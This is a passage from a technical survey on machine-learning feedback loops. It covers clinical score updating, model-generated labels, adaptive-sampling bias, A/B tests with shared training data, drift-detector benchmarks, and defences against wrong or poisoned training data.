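Giving a model its own prediction as an input can help it learn how its predictions affect outcomes. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) reports experiments in which this sometimes improved accuracy dramatically. But the same model could then bring about very different outcomes depending on the rule for choosing among its predictions, so someone still has to decide which outcomes are desirable.

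### Naive updating of clinical scores

Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2021), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, study hospitals that regularly replace their risk scores. In what they call naive updating, analysts replace the old score with one fitted to the latest patients, ignoring the care that the old score prompted. For example, if a score correctly identifies a drug as dangerous, doctors may take high-risk patients off it. The data for the next score then include patients who were on the drug when doctors assessed them but did well afterwards, so the new score underestimates the danger.

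Liley and colleagues assume that a higher score prompts a stronger intervention and that interventions reduce risk, so each new score is a decreasing function of the last, as in the one-number example. This function has one stable value, and successive scores fall on alternate sides of it. If the function's slope at the stable value is −1 or steeper, the scores settle into alternating between two values, unless they start exactly at the stable one.

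These results hold even if every score fits its data perfectly and the patient population never changes, so more data would not solve the problem. Liley and colleagues also show that scores that do converge generally do not minimise harm for a given budget of care. They construct a case in which a better-fitting method has worse observed performance once interventions are in place, which could lead managers to reject the better score.

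Naive updating works if a score only informs patients of their prospects and nobody acts on it. Otherwise, one remedy is a hold-out set of randomly chosen patients for whom nobody calculates a score. Their outcomes show the risk patients face without score-guided care. In the hospital example, 500 hold-out patients would be enough to estimate the 30% risk with a standard error of about 2 percentage points, but about 50 more of them would suffer complications than if they had received score-guided care. Liley and colleagues therefore stress the ethical problem with this remedy.

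Another remedy is to model the care explicitly, which requires records of what clinicians did and when. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) discusses models that fix a treatment's effect at its known causal value. This can make them less accurate, because in ordinary patient records the apparent effect often has the opposite sign. For example, people who take blood-pressure drugs may have more heart attacks than others because doctors prescribe the drugs to people at high risk. The paper instead proposes using a purely predictive model to estimate the risk at the first visit under current treatment, and a causal model to handle later changes in treatment.

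Testing a score raises the same difficulty as fitting it. *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* distinguishes two errors. Including treated patients causes "outcome bias", because treatment may have prevented the event that the score correctly predicted. Excluding them causes selection bias, because untreated patients usually have low scores. Analysts can reweight patients by their probability of treatment, but only if treatment is assigned partly at random, which a strict cut-off rules out. Temporarily pausing the intervention or randomising it would allow a fair test.

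### A simulation with 130,000 admissions

In *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022) tried to estimate how much damage such loops could do in intensive care. They used records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston and five Mount Sinai facilities in New York. The records covered 130,000 critical-care admissions, according to *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Mount Sinai's press release on the version published in 2023.

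The researchers trained models on the old records and then altered some outcomes to imitate the models' effects. They did not observe models in use. If a model correctly predicted a death, for example, the simulation might change the record to survival, as though the warning had saved the patient. The "effective intervention rate" is the share of correct warnings that prevent the outcome.

In the first scenario, Vaid and colleagues divided the Boston records into ten periods and retrained a mortality model after each. They set its alarm threshold to catch 90% of deaths. At an effective intervention rate of only 5%, one retraining had these effects:

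| Measure | Without model effects | After one retraining |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC (ranking of patients by risk) | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| AUPRC (balance of missed deaths and false alarms) | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| Specificity (share of survivors without an alarm) | 0.44 | 0.27 |

Out of 1,000 survivors, the number with a false alarm would rise from 560 to 730. Performance stabilised after two or three retrainings. Averaged over all retrainings, specificity fell from 0.60 to 0.48 at a 5% intervention rate and to 0.41 at 50%. The retrained models tended to underestimate risk.

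This effect is surprisingly large for so few prevented deaths, and part of it may come from another assumption. The main simulations also included neglect, in which 1% of the patients whom the model correctly rated as safe die because staff watch them less closely. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients would die without intervention. The model flags 90 of them, and preventing 5% of those deaths saves four or five patients. At a specificity of 0.44, the model also rates as safe about 400 patients who would otherwise survive, and about four of them die of neglect. The simulation would then add nearly as many unexpected deaths as it prevents. Deaths among apparently safe patients are especially damaging because the alarm threshold must drop to keep catching 90% of all deaths. Vaid and colleagues state that retraining also harms a model when neglect is excluded, but the headline figures combine both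 effects.

In the second scenario, the Mount Sinai hospitals use a model that predicts acute kidney injury before they develop a new model to predict death. Using the first model can damage the second model's training data, because preventing a kidney injury may also prevent a death that would have followed. Of the 1,074 deaths in that data, 404 were linked to kidney injury. The simulation reversed 18 of these 404 deaths at a 5% intervention rate and 185 at 50%. At the higher rate, the mortality model's AUROC fell only from 0.86 to 0.83, but its AUPRC fell from 0.23 to 0.16.

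The third scenario ran both models at once. Acting on one model's prediction changes the patient's condition, so the simulation treated the other model's existing prediction as invalid. When staff acted on 10% of correct warnings, 118 of 23,053 kidney predictions and 141 mortality predictions were counted as invalid. At 75%, the numbers rose to 5,841 and 6,962. These counts depend heavily on the simulation's assumption, since a small change in treatment may leave the other prediction almost as good as before.

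For the first two scenarios, Vaid and colleagues tried giving the model information on which patients had already received care because of a prediction, or removing those patients from the training data. Both corrections helped only partly, and both require hospitals to record whose care a prediction affected.

The simulation leaves out much of how clinicians behave because it assumes fixed rates of response to the model's warnings. Real doctors choose whom to treat, may have noticed the danger without a warning, and leave traces of the treatment in the record. The study also used models that give only yes-or-no warnings, although many hospitals use continuous risk scores. It shows how retraining could fail, but its percentages do not estimate what has happened in hospitals.

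### When the model writes the labels

In the clinical examples, the model changes real outcomes, but a model can also supply its own training labels without changing any outcome. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) considers an image-tagging model trained on photographs from the internet. Some users post new photographs online with the model's tags, and the developers later collect both as training data.

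Suppose two thirds of the healthcare workers in the photographs are nurses and one third are doctors, and the model cannot tell them apart. It will be right most often if it tags them all as nurses. But adding 1,000 photographs tagged this way to 3,000 correctly tagged ones raises the share tagged as nurses from 67% to 75%. If the model instead tags a random two thirds of the new photographs as nurses, it is right less often but the share stays the same.

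Taori and Hashimoto call a training method consistently calibrated if the model's outputs have nearly the same bias as its training data. Let $\delta$ be the largest amount of bias that one round of training adds. If each round brings $m$ new records with human labels and $k$ with labels from the model, the total added bias never exceeds

$$\frac{m+k}{m}\,\delta$$

To derive the long-run limit, let $q=k/(m+k)$ be the model's share of new labels and $B$ the bias that has built up in the training data. The model's bias is at most $B+\delta$. Human labels add no bias, so in the worst case $B$ settles at $q(B+\delta)$. Solving for $B$ gives a model bias of $B+\delta=\delta/(1-q)$, which equals the expression above.

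If half the new labels come from the model, the bias can at most double from its one-round value, and if 80% do, it can grow fivefold. If the city used the air-quality model's own estimates as labels for the 990 sensors without a reference station, only 10 in every 1,000 labels would come from reference stations, and the bias could grow 100-fold. Even if the stations were representative of the city, a one-round bias of 0.1 ppb could grow to 10 ppb.

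The experiments mostly followed this pattern. In the first, Taori and Hashimoto retrained an image classifier over 90 rounds, with dogs in half of the images. Although the model supplied 80% of the new labels, the share of "dog" predictions rose by only 0.8 percentage points. Accuracy improved by 1.6 percentage points because the training set had grown tenfold, so feedback does not always outweigh the benefit of more data.

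A second model labelled people's activities and gender. For activities in which about 70% of the people in the data were women, it initially predicted "female" 90% of the time. After 16 rounds, this rose to 97% when the model supplied 80% of the labels, and to 95% when it supplied half. It also predicted "male" more often for activities in which most people were men. The starting bias was so large that the formula's upper limit exceeded 100%, so it did not restrict how far the bias could grow.

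With the small language model GPT-2, the result depended on how the model generated text. Taori and Hashimoto counted quotation marks as a sign of repetitive text. When the model drew words at random from the more probable ones, the average count per text rose from 0.4 to 0.6 over 13 rounds. When it searched for the most probable text, the average rose from 2.5 to 5.7, above the formula's upper limit. They believe this happened because the search method isn't guaranteed to be calibrated. Deliberately overfitting the model to its training data lowered the final average to 0.8 but made the model much worse at predicting unseen text.

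All these experiments assume that new human labels keep arriving at a steady rate and that the inputs don't change in response to the model. If human labels stopped, $m$ would be zero and the formula would set no limit.

A feedback loop can also make a model look more accurate than it is. In *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect*, Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov (2024) mention a house-price model that learns from purchases it has recommended. The more closely buyers and sellers follow its estimates, the more closely the recorded prices match them. In the paper's mathematical analysis, which the researchers tested only on synthetic data, a model's measured errors can shrink towards zero or grow without limit. If the errors shrink, an operator would see near-perfect accuracy, although the model might have learned little about what buyers would otherwise pay.

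### Averages from data that a system chose to collect

Measurements can be wrong even if predictions don't affect outcomes. A recommender records clicks only on the articles it shows, and it shows an article more often if its early readers clicked. Nie, Tian and colleagues prove in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (2018) that under such rules, the recorded average for each option tends to be too low.

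Take two options, A and B, that each succeed half the time. The system tries each once and gives the third trial to the leader, choosing at random if they are tied. Four equally likely results can follow from the first two trials:

| A's first trial | B's first trial | Third trial | A's expected average at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | Failure | A | 0.75 |
| Failure | Success | B | 0 |
| Success | Success | A or B | 0.875 |
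| Failure | Failure | A or B | 0.125 |

In the first row, A has one success and an even chance of another, so its expected average is 1.5 successes in two trials, or 0.75. In the second row, A never gets another trial and its average stays at 0. The mean of the four values is 0.4375, although A's true success rate is 0.5. The same applies to B.

The bias arises because a lucky start leads to more trials, which pull the average back towards the true value, while an unlucky start often goes uncorrected. The three trials together still succeed half the time on average, so the total click rate would not show the bias.

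Nie and colleagues prove the result for any rule with two properties. A better record must never make the system less likely to choose an option, and when the system passes over an option, that option's results must not affect which of the others it picks. Many standard methods for balancing exploration and exploitation have both properties. In simulations with five options and 40 trials, a rule that always chose the option with the highest average so far produced averages about 0.37 standard deviations too low. Methods that keep exploring gradually correct the average of the best option, but a rule that never retries an unlucky option leaves that option's average uncorrected even after 1,000 trials.

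This is compatible with the winner's curse, the tendency of a winning option's recorded result to be too high. The option that leads at a given moment has probably been lucky, but the average for any option named in advance tends to be too low.

One correction is to collect two results each time, using the first to decide what to try next and only the second to estimate the average. This removes the bias but leaves half the data out of the estimate. In the simulations, its mean squared error was usually higher than that of the uncorrected averages. A second method calculates how likely the system was to make each of its choices and adjusts the estimates accordingly. It removed more than 80% of the bias and usually reduced the total error too. But analysts must know the exact selection rule, and the system must add some randomness to its choices while collecting the data.

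### A/B tests with shared training data

In an A/B test, a company randomly assigns users to two versions of a product and compares the results. The comparison is normally fair, but if both versions are learning algorithms that train on everyone's data, what each one does also helps or harms the other. *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) calls the resulting error symbiosis bias.

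Suppose version A often recommends new videos, while version B sticks to those with a good record. If each ran alone, users would watch 10% of A's recommendations and 8% of B's, because B would rarely discover good new videos. In a test where both versions learn from the same data, B can recommend the good videos A finds without having to try unproven ones itself. Users might then watch 10.5% of B's recommendations and only 9.5% of A's. The company would choose B, and B's results would fall once A's discoveries stopped.

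Brennan and colleagues simulated 100 users and 1,000 items and found that an ordinary test could exaggerate an algorithm's success almost tenfold in the worst cases. They also looked for this bias in a real test on a recommender with millions of users. Countries making up 25% of the test got a new version that promoted recently published material, and the other countries kept the old version, but both versions trained on shared data.

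Among the countries with the old version, users watched more recent material during the test where viewing habits were similar to those in the treated countries, as would be expected if training data carried the effect across. In the treated countries, the correlation was close to zero. Brennan and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is suggestive rather than conclusive, because it rests on a comparison of countries before and during the test. Countries with similar tastes may have shared some other trend.

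The designs in the table below reduce the bias, but each has a drawback. Brennan and colleagues compare the first three. *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (Si, 2024) proposes the fourth and compares it with the fifth.

| Design | How it works | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Data-diverted | Each version trains only on its own users' data | Less training data, which may hurt one version more |
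| Cluster-randomised | Groups of similar users receive the same version | Less precise results, and some data still cross between groups |
| User-corpus co-diverted | Each version has its own users and its own items | Less data and fewer items to recommend |
| Weighted training | Each version gives more weight to records it would probably have produced | An additional model and two separately trained systems |
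| Snapshot | Neither version learns during the test | The test leaves out the effects of learning |

In the simulation by Brennan and colleagues, giving each version its own users and items reduced the bias most at the main setting, and clustering reduced it least. But clustering did not introduce an opposite bias by depriving the algorithms of data. The ranking of the methods changed with the algorithms and with how strongly users followed recommendations.

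Weighted training estimates how likely each record was to come from each version. Suppose the two versions have equal numbers of users, and long videos make up 60% of the new version's records and 40% of the old one's. A long-video record then has a 60% chance of coming from the new version. Dividing 60% by the new version's 50% share of users gives the record a weight of 1.2 in the new version's training. Its weight in the old version's training is 0.8, or 40% divided by 50%. Each version can then use all the data while learning from the mixture it would have produced alone.

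Si tested this on a simulated video platform with 1.28 million users per test and repeated each test 100 times. When both versions trained on the pooled data, the estimated effect on the share of short videos was off by 1.8 percentage points on average. Training each version on its own data reduced the error to 0.3 points, and weighting reduced it to 0.2. But when only 20% of users received the new version, the error with separate data was 1.9 points in the opposite direction, about as large as the error with pooling.

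Removing the bias made false positives more common. When Si compared two identical versions, a standard test should have reported a difference in only 5% of runs. For the share of short videos, it reported one in 4% of runs with pooled data, 45% with weighting and 94% with separate data. Two models trained on separate data come to differ by chance, but the usual formula for the margin of error counts only the differences between users. A company that separates its data therefore also needs a new way to calculate uncertainty.

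*Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) examines when a biased test still picks the better of two algorithms that learn by trying options. In advertising auctions, only the winning bid leaves a training record, and *BAFF* (2026) considers how many of the other version's records each version should keep. Keeping them all biases the comparison, but removing the bias by keeping none leaves both models with too little data. The paper traces the bias to differences in which advertisement the versions rank first and how much they bid, both of which operators can observe during a test.

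## How drift detectors perform in controlled tests

The guarantees for CUSUM and ADWIN hold only under conditions that real data rarely meet, so researchers also test detectors experimentally. Most tests use synthetic streams, in which a program generates records and changes the underlying rule at a chosen point. In the SEA generator, for example, each record contains three random numbers, and its class depends on whether two of them add up to more than a threshold. If the program changes the threshold at record 10,000, researchers know that real drift occurs there and can compare that position with the detector's alarms.

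### Measures of detection quality

Komorniczak (2026), in *How well does Classification Accuracy capture Concept Drift Detection Quality?*, describes the usual measures:

- The missed detection rate (MDR) is the share of changes for which no alarm comes.
- The mean time to detection (MTD) is the average number of records between a change and its alarm. It ignores missed changes.
- The mean time between false alarms (MTFA) is the average number of records from one false alarm to the next.

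The mean time ratio combines all three:

$$\text{MTR}=\frac{\text{MTFA}}{\text{MTD}}\times(1-\text{MDR})$$

A detector that catches three of four changes, takes 500 records on average to catch them, and raises a false alarm every 10,000 records has a ratio of (10,000 / 500) × 0.75 = 15, where a higher ratio is better.

Most detectors monitor a classifier's errors, so their scores also depend on the classifier. *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle, 2026) tested three detectors on one synthetic stream with gradual drift, using two classifiers. Naive Bayes is a simple classifier that treats the inputs as independent of each other, and a Hoeffding tree is a decision tree that grows as records arrive.

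| Classifier | Detector | Records between false alarms | Delay in records | Missed changes | MTR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | ADWIN | 9,728 | 518 | 40% | 10.4 |
| Naive Bayes | CUSUM | 91,195 | 2,858 | 60% | 14.2 |
| Naive Bayes | DDM | 238,456 | 2,689 | 70% | 29.6 |
| Hoeffding tree | ADWIN | 6,846 | 603 | 20% | 8.8 |
| Hoeffding tree | CUSUM | 70,801 | 975 | 40% | 40.4 |
| Hoeffding tree | DDM | 1,408 | 711 | 40% | 1.1 |

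DDM has the best ratio with naive Bayes and the worst with the tree. With naive Bayes, it missed 70% of the changes and still had the best ratio, only because its false alarms were so rare. An operator who cares most about missed changes would choose ADWIN, which has a low ratio with both classifiers.

Scores also depend on how long after a change an alarm still counts as a detection. Iovine and colleagues measure this period from the start of a change, while *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) measures it from the end. A late alarm for a slow change could therefore count as a detection in one benchmark and a false alarm in the other.

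### Why real streams rarely allow such tests

In most real streams, nobody knows when the changes happened. Electricity, one of the most popular test streams, contains 45,312 half-hourly records from the electricity market in New South Wales, Australia, between May 1996 and December 1998. The task is to predict whether the price will rise or fall. *AIBL* (2026) reports no recovery times for this stream because its change points are not marked. In *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Charts for Detecting Concept Drift* (2012), adding a detector raised accuracy on the same data, but the researchers could not tell whether it had found sudden changes or an accumulation of gradual ones.

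When drift is slow, even the right answer may be unclear. *The Window Dilemma* (Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl, 2026) gives the example of an average that climbs in small steps from 0 to 10. A detector that compares the two halves of this period finds a difference of only about 5. Other ways of splitting the same records give other answers.

Cerqueira and colleagues shuffle the records of a real dataset to remove any existing drift, then introduce a change at a random point, for instance by swapping two class labels. Of the 14 detectors they tested on seven datasets, SEED, STEPD and ABCD were most consistently among the best. Tuning a detector's settings on six datasets and testing it on the seventh also gave better results than using the default settings. But shuffling removes seasonal patterns and the similarity between neighbouring records, both of which can cause false alarms in practice.

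### Fifteen methods on eight streams

Khan and Sadaoui compared 11 single detectors, each attached to one classifier, and four ensembles, which combine several models and replace or reweight the weak ones. Each of their six synthetic streams had 40,000 records and three changes. The sudden changes came at records 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000, and each gradual change was spread over 1,000 records. The two real streams were the Electricity dataset and five days of network traffic for detecting intrusions.

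The table gives the average AUROC of the resulting classifiers, where 0.5 is guessing. All used Hoeffding trees.

| Method | Sudden drift | Gradual drift | Real streams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive Random Forest (ensemble) | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.73 |
| Accuracy Weighted Ensemble | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Accuracy Updated Ensemble | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Dynamic Weighted Majority (ensemble) | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
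| Fisher Test Drift Detector | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Moving-average chart (EWMA) | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| Early Drift Detection Method | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| ADWIN | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.76 |

(For the Accuracy Updated Ensemble under gradual drift, the paper prints 0.72, but its three scores average 0.79.)

Adaptive Random Forest performed best under both sudden and gradual drift, but the Accuracy Updated Ensemble performed best on the real streams. Among the single detectors, the Fisher test was best under sudden drift, and six methods tied at 0.60 under gradual drift.

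The differences between single detectors mean little. On two of the three gradual streams, the tree had an AUROC between 0.47 and 0.52 with every detector, which is about chance. The results for the real streams also call for caution, because the paper's figures for two separate groups of detectors match in almost every cell, including one outlier of 0.38 in each.

The forest's lead does not prove that it detects drift better either. It has a drift detector for each tree, but it also combines many trees and trains replacements in the background, which could also explain its lead. Khan and Sadaoui knew where the synthetic changes were but did not report detection delays or false alarms.

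### Accuracy as a stand-in for detection quality

Komorniczak tested whether a classifier's accuracy reflects the quality of its drift detector, using a detector that raised alarms at random. Each synthetic stream had 500 blocks of 200 records. A classifier learned from the first block and changed only when an alarm triggered a rebuild.

Across 500 streams with 3 to 25 sudden changes, accuracy was most strongly related to the missed detection rate, rising as the random alarms missed fewer changes. But higher accuracy also went with more false alarms and with alarms further from the true changes. This makes sense if rebuilding the model does little harm. A false alarm replaces one model trained on 200 records with another, whereas a missed change leaves an outdated model in use.

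The pattern held for all five types of classifier, but not for all seven stream generators. Changes in the Sine and AGRAWAL streams barely affected accuracy, so accuracy was almost useless for judging detection. When changes were gradual, late alarms did less harm, and several alarms for the same change could raise accuracy further.

Komorniczak made alarms more frequent in streams with more changes, so the experiment doesn't cover detectors that fire far too often or hardly ever.

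### Repeating the last label

Researchers usually score stream classifiers by test-then-train, also called prequential evaluation. If $\hat y_i$ is the prediction for record $i$ and $y_i$ is its label, the accuracy after $t$ records is

$$A_t=\frac1t\sum_{i=1}^{t}\mathbf{1}[\hat y_i=y_i]$$

where the term in the sum is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. Every record serves first as a test and then as training data, so no separate test set is necessary. In *AIBL*, the first 5,000 Electricity records initialised the models, the next 5,000 served to choose settings, and only the remaining 35,312 counted towards the score.

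The weakness of this method is that the previous label is always known. Žliobaitė (2013), in *How good is the Electricity benchmark for evaluating concept drift adaptation*, tried a rule that ignores the inputs and predicts that the price will do whatever it did in the last half hour. The price falls in 58% of records. If successive labels were independent, the rule would be right with probability

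$$0.58^2+0.42^2\approx 0.51$$

On the Electricity data stream, a method that predicts each label by repeating the previous one was right 85% of the time, because rises and falls in price come in runs. At that rate, an average run lasts between three and four hours. Only two of the 12 other methods that Žliobaitė tested did better, and 11 of 17 published results on this stream were worse.

Žliobaitė then used random alarms to restart a model that predicts the most common label since its last restart. Without alarms, the model predicted a fall every time and scored 58%. Accuracy rose as the alarms became more frequent, and reached 85%, the same as the repeat-last-label rule, when the model restarted after every record.

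A classifier that only repeats the last label can score well even after accuracy is corrected for chance. Cohen's kappa rescales accuracy so that 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. In tests by Gower-Winter and colleagues, repeating the last label still had a kappa of 0.69 on the Electricity dataset. Kappa accounts for some labels being more common than others, but not for the same label often occurring several times in a row. Žliobaitė therefore recommends reporting the repeat-last-label score next to any other result.

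### Rebuilding at fixed intervals

Albert Bifet, one of ADWIN's inventors, showed in *Classifier concept drift detection and the illusion of progress* (2017) that a "detector" that detects nothing can beat real ones. It raises an alarm every 60 records regardless of the data. Wares, Isaacs and Elyan (2021), in *Burst detection-based selective classifier resetting*, give the accuracies on Electricity with naive Bayes:

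| Rule for rebuilding the classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Every 60 records | 86.2% |
| Early Drift Detection Method | 84.8% |
| DDM | 81.2% |
| CUSUM | 79.2% |
| Page–Hinkley test (a relative of CUSUM) | 78.0% |

Sixty half-hours are 30 hours, so the rebuilt classifier always works from very recent prices. It scores only about one point higher than simply repeating the last label, so it has learned little beyond those prices.

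Gower-Winter and colleagues repeated both comparisons on 11 streams, most of them real, and found that each shortcut works on some popular streams and fails on others. Resetting naive Bayes every 60 records scored 86.3% on Electricity, again beating DDM and ADWIN, which each scored about 82%. But on a stream of insect recordings with sudden changes, ADWIN scored 63.2% and fixed resets only 54.2%. Repeating the last label was the best of all methods on a forest-cover stream, at 91.4%, but was never right on a stream of images from Venice.

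### Detectors that need no labels

Label-free detectors need no labels to monitor a stream, but retraining the model after an alarm still requires some. *STUDD* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2021) therefore reports both the quality of the predictions and the share of records whose labels were used for training. Its detector, also called STUDD, trains a second model to imitate the main one and raises an alarm when the two begin to disagree more often.

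They compared ten methods on 19 streams. A rank of 1 would mean the best kappa on every stream.

| Method | Average rank | Electricity: kappa (labels used) | Insects, sudden drift: kappa (labels used) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining at fixed intervals | 4.2 | 0.52 (99%) | 0.74 (94%) |
| Monitoring errors | 4.3 | 0.49 (73%) | 0.79 (19%) |
| Monitoring each input | 4.5 | 0.52 (99%) | 0.78 (66%) |
| STUDD | 7.0 | 0.40 (18%) | 0.79 (19%) |
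| Never retraining | 7.8 | 0.28 (2%) | 0.56 (9%) |

Retraining at fixed intervals ranked best but used nearly all the labels. Monitoring each input did about as well on Electricity because it raised so many alarms that it was effectively retraining on a fixed schedule. On the insect stream, STUDD predicted better than the schedule with about a fifth of the labels. But on a bicycle-rental stream it raised no alarms, and its kappa was 0.02, compared with 0.33 for the schedule. The label shares for error monitoring are too low because they omit the labels needed to measure the errors.

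Werner, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Computational Performance Engineering for Unsupervised Concept Drift Detection*, found a similar trade-off on the forest-cover stream. A detector that monitored the inputs was slightly more accurate than retraining every 5,000 records and needed half the labels. STUDD needed only 3% of the labels, but it was less accurate than scheduled retraining and by far the slowest method.

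Other label-free detectors monitor the model's uncertainty. Under Sanderink's bound, they cannot detect a change that leaves the inputs as they were, but many real changes affect the inputs too. In *An Empirical Study of Uncertainty Estimation Techniques for Detecting Drift*, Winter, Jourdan and colleagues (2023) fed the uncertainty of neural networks into ADWIN on seven streams. Five ways of estimating uncertainty detected drift about equally well, although one, SWAG, gave markedly more realistic confidence levels.

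To test whether the detector's timing mattered, Winter and colleagues also retrained the SWAG network at evenly spaced moments, as many times as the detector had triggered retraining. The scores below are Matthews correlation coefficients, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Stream | Retrainings | Timed by the detector | Evenly spaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas sensors | 52 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Electricity | 7 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
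| Insects, sudden | 6 | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| Insects, incremental | 4 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Venice images | 52 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Insects, incremental and sudden | 25 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Insects, incremental and recurring | 21 | 0.30 | 0.34 |

The detector did better than even spacing on three streams, worse on three and the same on one. Its average was 0.43, against 0.41 for even spacing. Even this small difference may overstate the detector's advantage, because ADWIN's sensitivity setting ranged from 0.1 to $10^{-20}$ between streams, and an operator would have to choose it without knowing the result.

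### Choosing between a detector and a schedule

These tests give little reason to prefer a detector where labels are plentiful and retraining takes little compute. The choice of model often matters more. Gower-Winter and colleagues compared an ordinary random forest, retrained at fixed intervals on all past records, with Adaptive Random Forest, which has built-in detectors. When both could learn only at those intervals, the ordinary forest was more accurate on eight of the 11 streams. It was less accurate on Electricity and both insect streams, where old records probably hurt accuracy more.

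A detector is easier to justify where labels are expensive and changes are sudden and rare, as on the insect stream where STUDD did well. Before relying on one, an operator can compare it with retraining at regular intervals using the same number of labels. An alarm may also be useful in ways that accuracy doesn't measure, such as prompting someone to inspect a sensor.

Tests on synthetic streams cannot settle the choice of detector, because their designers decide how often drift occurs. Suppose a detector catches 90% of changes and raises a false alarm every 10,000 records. If the stream changes every 5,000 records, 64% of the detector's alarms are genuine, compared with only about 4% if it changes every 200,000. The usual generators also simulate only changes in the world being measured, so these tests cannot show how often an alarm in a real network would come from a worn filter or a software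 update.

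## Controlled experiments with wrong, misleading or hostile input

The benchmark streams for drift detectors mostly contain correct records about a changing world. In other experiments, researchers deliberately add false records, so they know which ones a system should have ignored. A rule that holds back false records usually also holds back correct records of real changes.

### The price of limiting each update

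Take a running average $m$ that moves 5% of the way towards each new reading $x_t$:

$$m_t=m_{t-1}+0.05\,(x_t-m_{t-1})$$

The true value is 0, and the readings are exact except for a random 5% that are 100 too high. The average settles around 5, the mean of the readings.

One defence is clipping, which ignores the part of any deviation beyond a limit, here 10. A reading 100 above the average then counts as only 10 above it. The average settles where the upward pushes from the bad readings balance the downward pulls from the good ones:

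$$0.05\times 10=0.95\times m,\qquad m\approx 0.53$$

Clipping therefore removes about 90% of the error. But suppose all the readings are correct and the true value jumps by 100. The ordinary average closes 5% of the remaining gap at each step and comes within 10 of the new value after 45 steps. The clipped average can move only 0.5 per step, so it takes 180 steps to get that close.

Changing the limit trades the error from bad readings against the wait after a true jump. A limit of 5 halves the error but doubles the wait to 360 steps. Discarding every reading more than 10 away from the average would remove the error in this example, but after a true jump of 100 the system would discard all the correct readings and stay at the old value forever.

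Clipping also depends on most readings being good. If 40% of the readings are bad, the clipped average settles 6.7 too high. If 60% are bad, it climbs to about 93, worse than the 60 an ordinary average would reach.

The system could lift the limit after five high readings in a row. If faults are independent, the chance that any given five readings are all bad is about one in three million, so such a run almost certainly means a real jump. But a stuck sensor or someone who keeps forging readings would also produce such a run, and the system would then learn the false value at full speed.

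### Tampering that no filter is sure to stop

Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, prove what is possible for a broad class of models that learn from one batch of data after another. Each update balances the average loss $L_t$ on the new batch against the distance from the previous model $w_{t-1}$:

$$w_t=\arg\min_{w}\left\{L_t(w)+\tfrac12\lVert w-w_{t-1}\rVert^2_{H_t}\right\}$$

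The defender chooses $H_t$, which sets how strongly each update keeps the model near its previous parameters. The simplest case is a running average. With one parameter, a loss of $\tfrac12(w-x_t)^2$ and $H_t=19$, the model moves exactly 5% of the way to each reading. As $H_t$ grows towards infinity, the batch's effect approaches zero, which in the limit is the same as rejecting it.

An adversary alters some of the batches to keep the model from reaching the best solution. "Frequent" tampering affects a fixed share of batches, such as 5%, while "infrequent" tampering affects a limited number, no matter how long the stream runs. Tampering is "bounded" if its permitted size grows more slowly than the number of batches.

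| Tampering | Can the defender guarantee convergence to the best model? |
|---|---|
| Frequent, shifts the average of the data | No, even if bounded |
| Frequent, unbounded, adds only noise | No |
| Frequent, bounded, adds only noise | Yes, with a suitable $H_t$ |
| Infrequent, of any size or kind | Yes, with an additional check on recent updates |

The two negative results mean that in some cases no choice of $H_t$ makes the model converge, but the damage can still be small. The clipped average, for example, leaves a small error that never disappears. Frequent shifts are hard to stop because they look like legitimate changes in the data, so a setting that filters them out also prevents the model from learning what it should. Hu and Duan prove this for the case where all clean batches come from the same distribution, and real drift would make the defender's task harder.

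When tampering is infrequent, a large update may come from a bad batch damaging a sound model or a good batch repairing a damaged one. Hu and Duan's check combines the last two updates into a score in a way that cancels out the influence of all earlier batches. The system can then test the two latest batches without knowing whether the model was already damaged.

### Wrong labels in five online learners

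Defences with no such guarantee can do more harm than the bad data. *Online AutoML* (Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang, 2026) tested five online classifiers on network traffic from internet-connected devices. In one set of experiments, some of the training labels were replaced with wrong ones. The defence, adversarial training, added a deliberately corrupted copy of the data to each training batch, intended to teach the model to cope with corruption. The table shows accuracy in percent.

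| Classifier | No defence: clean | 40% wrong | All wrong | With defence: clean | 40% wrong | All wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding tree | 94 | 94 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Hoeffding adaptive tree | 94 | 94 | 6 | 94 | 6 | 70 |
| Adaptive Random Forest | 94 | 84 | 6 | 12 | 8 | 6 |
| Streaming Random Patches | 94 | 29 | 6 | 11 | 15 | 91 |
| Leveraging Bagging | 90 | 19 | 6 | 43 | 30 | 54 |

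Without the defence, the two single trees have the same accuracy, precision and F1 score as a model that always predicts the more common class, which makes up 94.2% of the records. They had probably learned only which class was more common, which would explain why they seem immune to 40% wrong labels. With two classes and 40% of the labels swapped, that class would still account for about 59% of the labels, so the prediction would not change.

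The defence brought four of the five classifiers below 50% accuracy on clean data. It worked best when every label was wrong, which is unlikely in practice. Part of the reason may be that, with two classes, corrupting a wrong label a second time makes it right again.

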